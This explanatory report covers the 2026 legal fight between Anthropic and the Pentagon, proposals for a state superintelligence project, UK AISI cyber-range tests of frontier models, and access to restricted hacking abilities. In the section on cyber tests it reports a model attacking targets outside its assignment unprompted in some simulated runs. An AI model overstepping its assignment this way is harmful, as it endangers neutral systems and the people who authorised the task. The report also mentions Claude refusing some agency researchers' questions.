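In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the Pentagon using Claude for mass surveillance of people inside the United States or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement. Dario Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose, and said that a supplier should not decide which military operations go ahead.

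President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which also let him bar other contractors from using its products in military work. Anthropic challenged both decisions.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling, 2026 | 27 August | 25 September |
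| Risk that the law covers | Sabotage by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No |

The two laws differ mainly in whose conduct they cover, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The Washington court held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the government had shown that Claude refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court found it reasonable to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought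 that the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority relied on the fact that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning is very broad, since every developer trains its models and most models refuse some requests. Under it, ordinary safety training in a commercial product could count as a military defect.

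Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. The Pentagon has ended its use of Claude, but removing the model took months because staff had built it so deeply into Maven.

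Unlike the Pentagon, civilian agencies have moved towards Anthropic. On 27 October the company announced a 40 per cent discount for federal, state and local government. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) repeats the company's claim that weekly use of its government product has grown about eightfold since February.

The original contract was worth little to Anthropic. Spread over two years, $200 million comes to $50 million every six months, or about 0.3 per cent of what the company earned in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could easily afford to lose that, but losing every customer that also works for the Pentagon would cost far more, so the designation is a greater threat than cancelling the contract. The dispute also suggests that armed forces value obedience at least as much as businesses do, since the Pentagon rejected a model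 that might not do what its commanders had authorised. Among businesses, OpenAI shelved a model that did things without its users' authorisation.

### Proposals for a state project

Some people want the state to build general AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach general AI before China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted earlier that year that the government would take over the work by 2027 or 2028. Supporters argue that only a state can protect such a system from foreign spies, and that a company should not control it.

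Critics replied that the commission offered little evidence that China was running such a race. Announcing an American project might well start one, or tempt China to sabotage the project. General AI also lacks a clear finishing line like the successful test of a bomb. A government with sole control of superintelligence would have few outside checks, so anyone worried about a company controlling it should worry about a government doing so too.

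Private companies now spend so much that lack of money is no longer a good reason for a state project. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American output in its most expensive year, a share that would be roughly $120 billion today. Four companies plan to spend six times that in 2026, though on data centres for all purposes. A state project would therefore mostly change who directs the work and who may see the results. The closest the United States has come to such a project is the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which gives scientists AI tools and access to the national laboratories' computers. The order that launched it compares the mission's ambition with the Manhattan Project's, but the aim is faster scientific discovery.

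China's published plans emphasise putting AI to use. A 2017 plan set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science and government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, examined 343 of the Chinese military's AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Much of this went on autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and equipment maintenance, which is broadly similar to what the Pentagon buys. Chinese companies talk openly about superintelligence, and the national AI fund now owns part of DeepSeek. No public document describes a central state project to build superintelligence, though a secret project might leave few traces.

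Trump announced the American "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a task force that will coordinate policy. It will not work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that five days before the announcement, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents. The term may now cover software as simple as a spam filter, so its use in American government documents no longer shows that anyone is trying to build superintelligence. Clayton's remark that "the risk of not being first is high" is better evidence of the motive.

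Companies' influence on the government is growing too. In September Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian to advise on future weapons. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company xAI already holds a Pentagon contract, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the arms company Anduril. Advisers who sell advanced weapons are unlikely to conclude that the armed forces need fewer of them. Three watchdog groups have sued over the project's secrecy, and a judge called its work "entirely opaque" in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026).

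### What the cyber tests found

Hacking is the best place to look for superhuman ability that states would pay for, because it is a contest and a computer can check the result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to gain full control, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, with ten times as much computing, and that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three out of ten attempts.

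If the steps were equally hard and independent, which they aren't, the model would need to succeed at each step about 96 per cent of the time to finish 30 per cent of its attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it would finish 72 per cent. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore take a model from finishing occasionally to finishing most of the time. But the simulated network had no staff defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target.

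The network test by itself shows the model doing, at great speed, an attack that experts can also do. The search for flaws comes closer to superhuman. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That flaw turned up during about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Perhaps no single run was cleverer than the best human specialist, but no team of specialists could search so much code for that price.

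Even in a competition run by DARPA, which ended in August 2025, the finalists relied on commercial language models. Their automatic systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs. The systems found 86 per cent of the flaws and repaired 68 per cent, at an average cost of about $152 a task.

The tests also found that models sometimes attack targets outside their assignment. In September 2026 AISI reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, did this unprompted in 29 per cent of simulated runs, against 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This would alarm a company that hires a tester, and it would trouble a military buyer because an attack that spreads to a neutral country's systems could widen a war.

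### Who may use the restricted abilities

In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. It did not put the model on general sale. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra to the public, but that version refuses advanced hacking requests. In September OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber abilities at first, and that it planned to widen access for defenders.

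Governments also get access to models by testing them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports agreements that let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, alongside older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A tester learns what a model can do without paying for it, but may not use it for operations. The NSA seems to have wanted operational use as well. In April, citing unnamed sources, Axios reported that the agency was using Mythos Preview even though its own department had declared Anthropic a risk. If the report is correct, the NSA's need for an advantage outweighed the department's objections.

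The state is the chief buyer of superhuman skill for attacking computers, but not for defending them. Banks and software companies have far more systems to protect than any agency, and they were the first customers for defence. Breaking into someone else's computer without permission is a crime in most countries unless a state does it, so agencies and their contractors are almost the only lawful buyers for attack. In 2019 one broker that sold to governments offered up to $2.5 million for a single way into Android phones. A machine that finds such flaws cheaply would save an agency a lot of money, but it would also help Google to repair them first.

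Restrictions are also hard to sustain. Within a few weeks of the Mythos results, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the same 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI was selling that model to the public, with safeguards. Once open-weight models reach the same level, nobody can control who uses them.

A state that wanted exclusive use of a model would have to compensate the developer for lost sales. If exclusivity cost Anthropic even a tenth of its revenue for the first half of 2026, the state would owe $1.6 billion for those six months, eight times the ceiling of Anthropic's two-year Pentagon contract. A government might pay that if it thought the advantage was large enough. So far, the American and British governments have preferred early access to models that other customers pay for.
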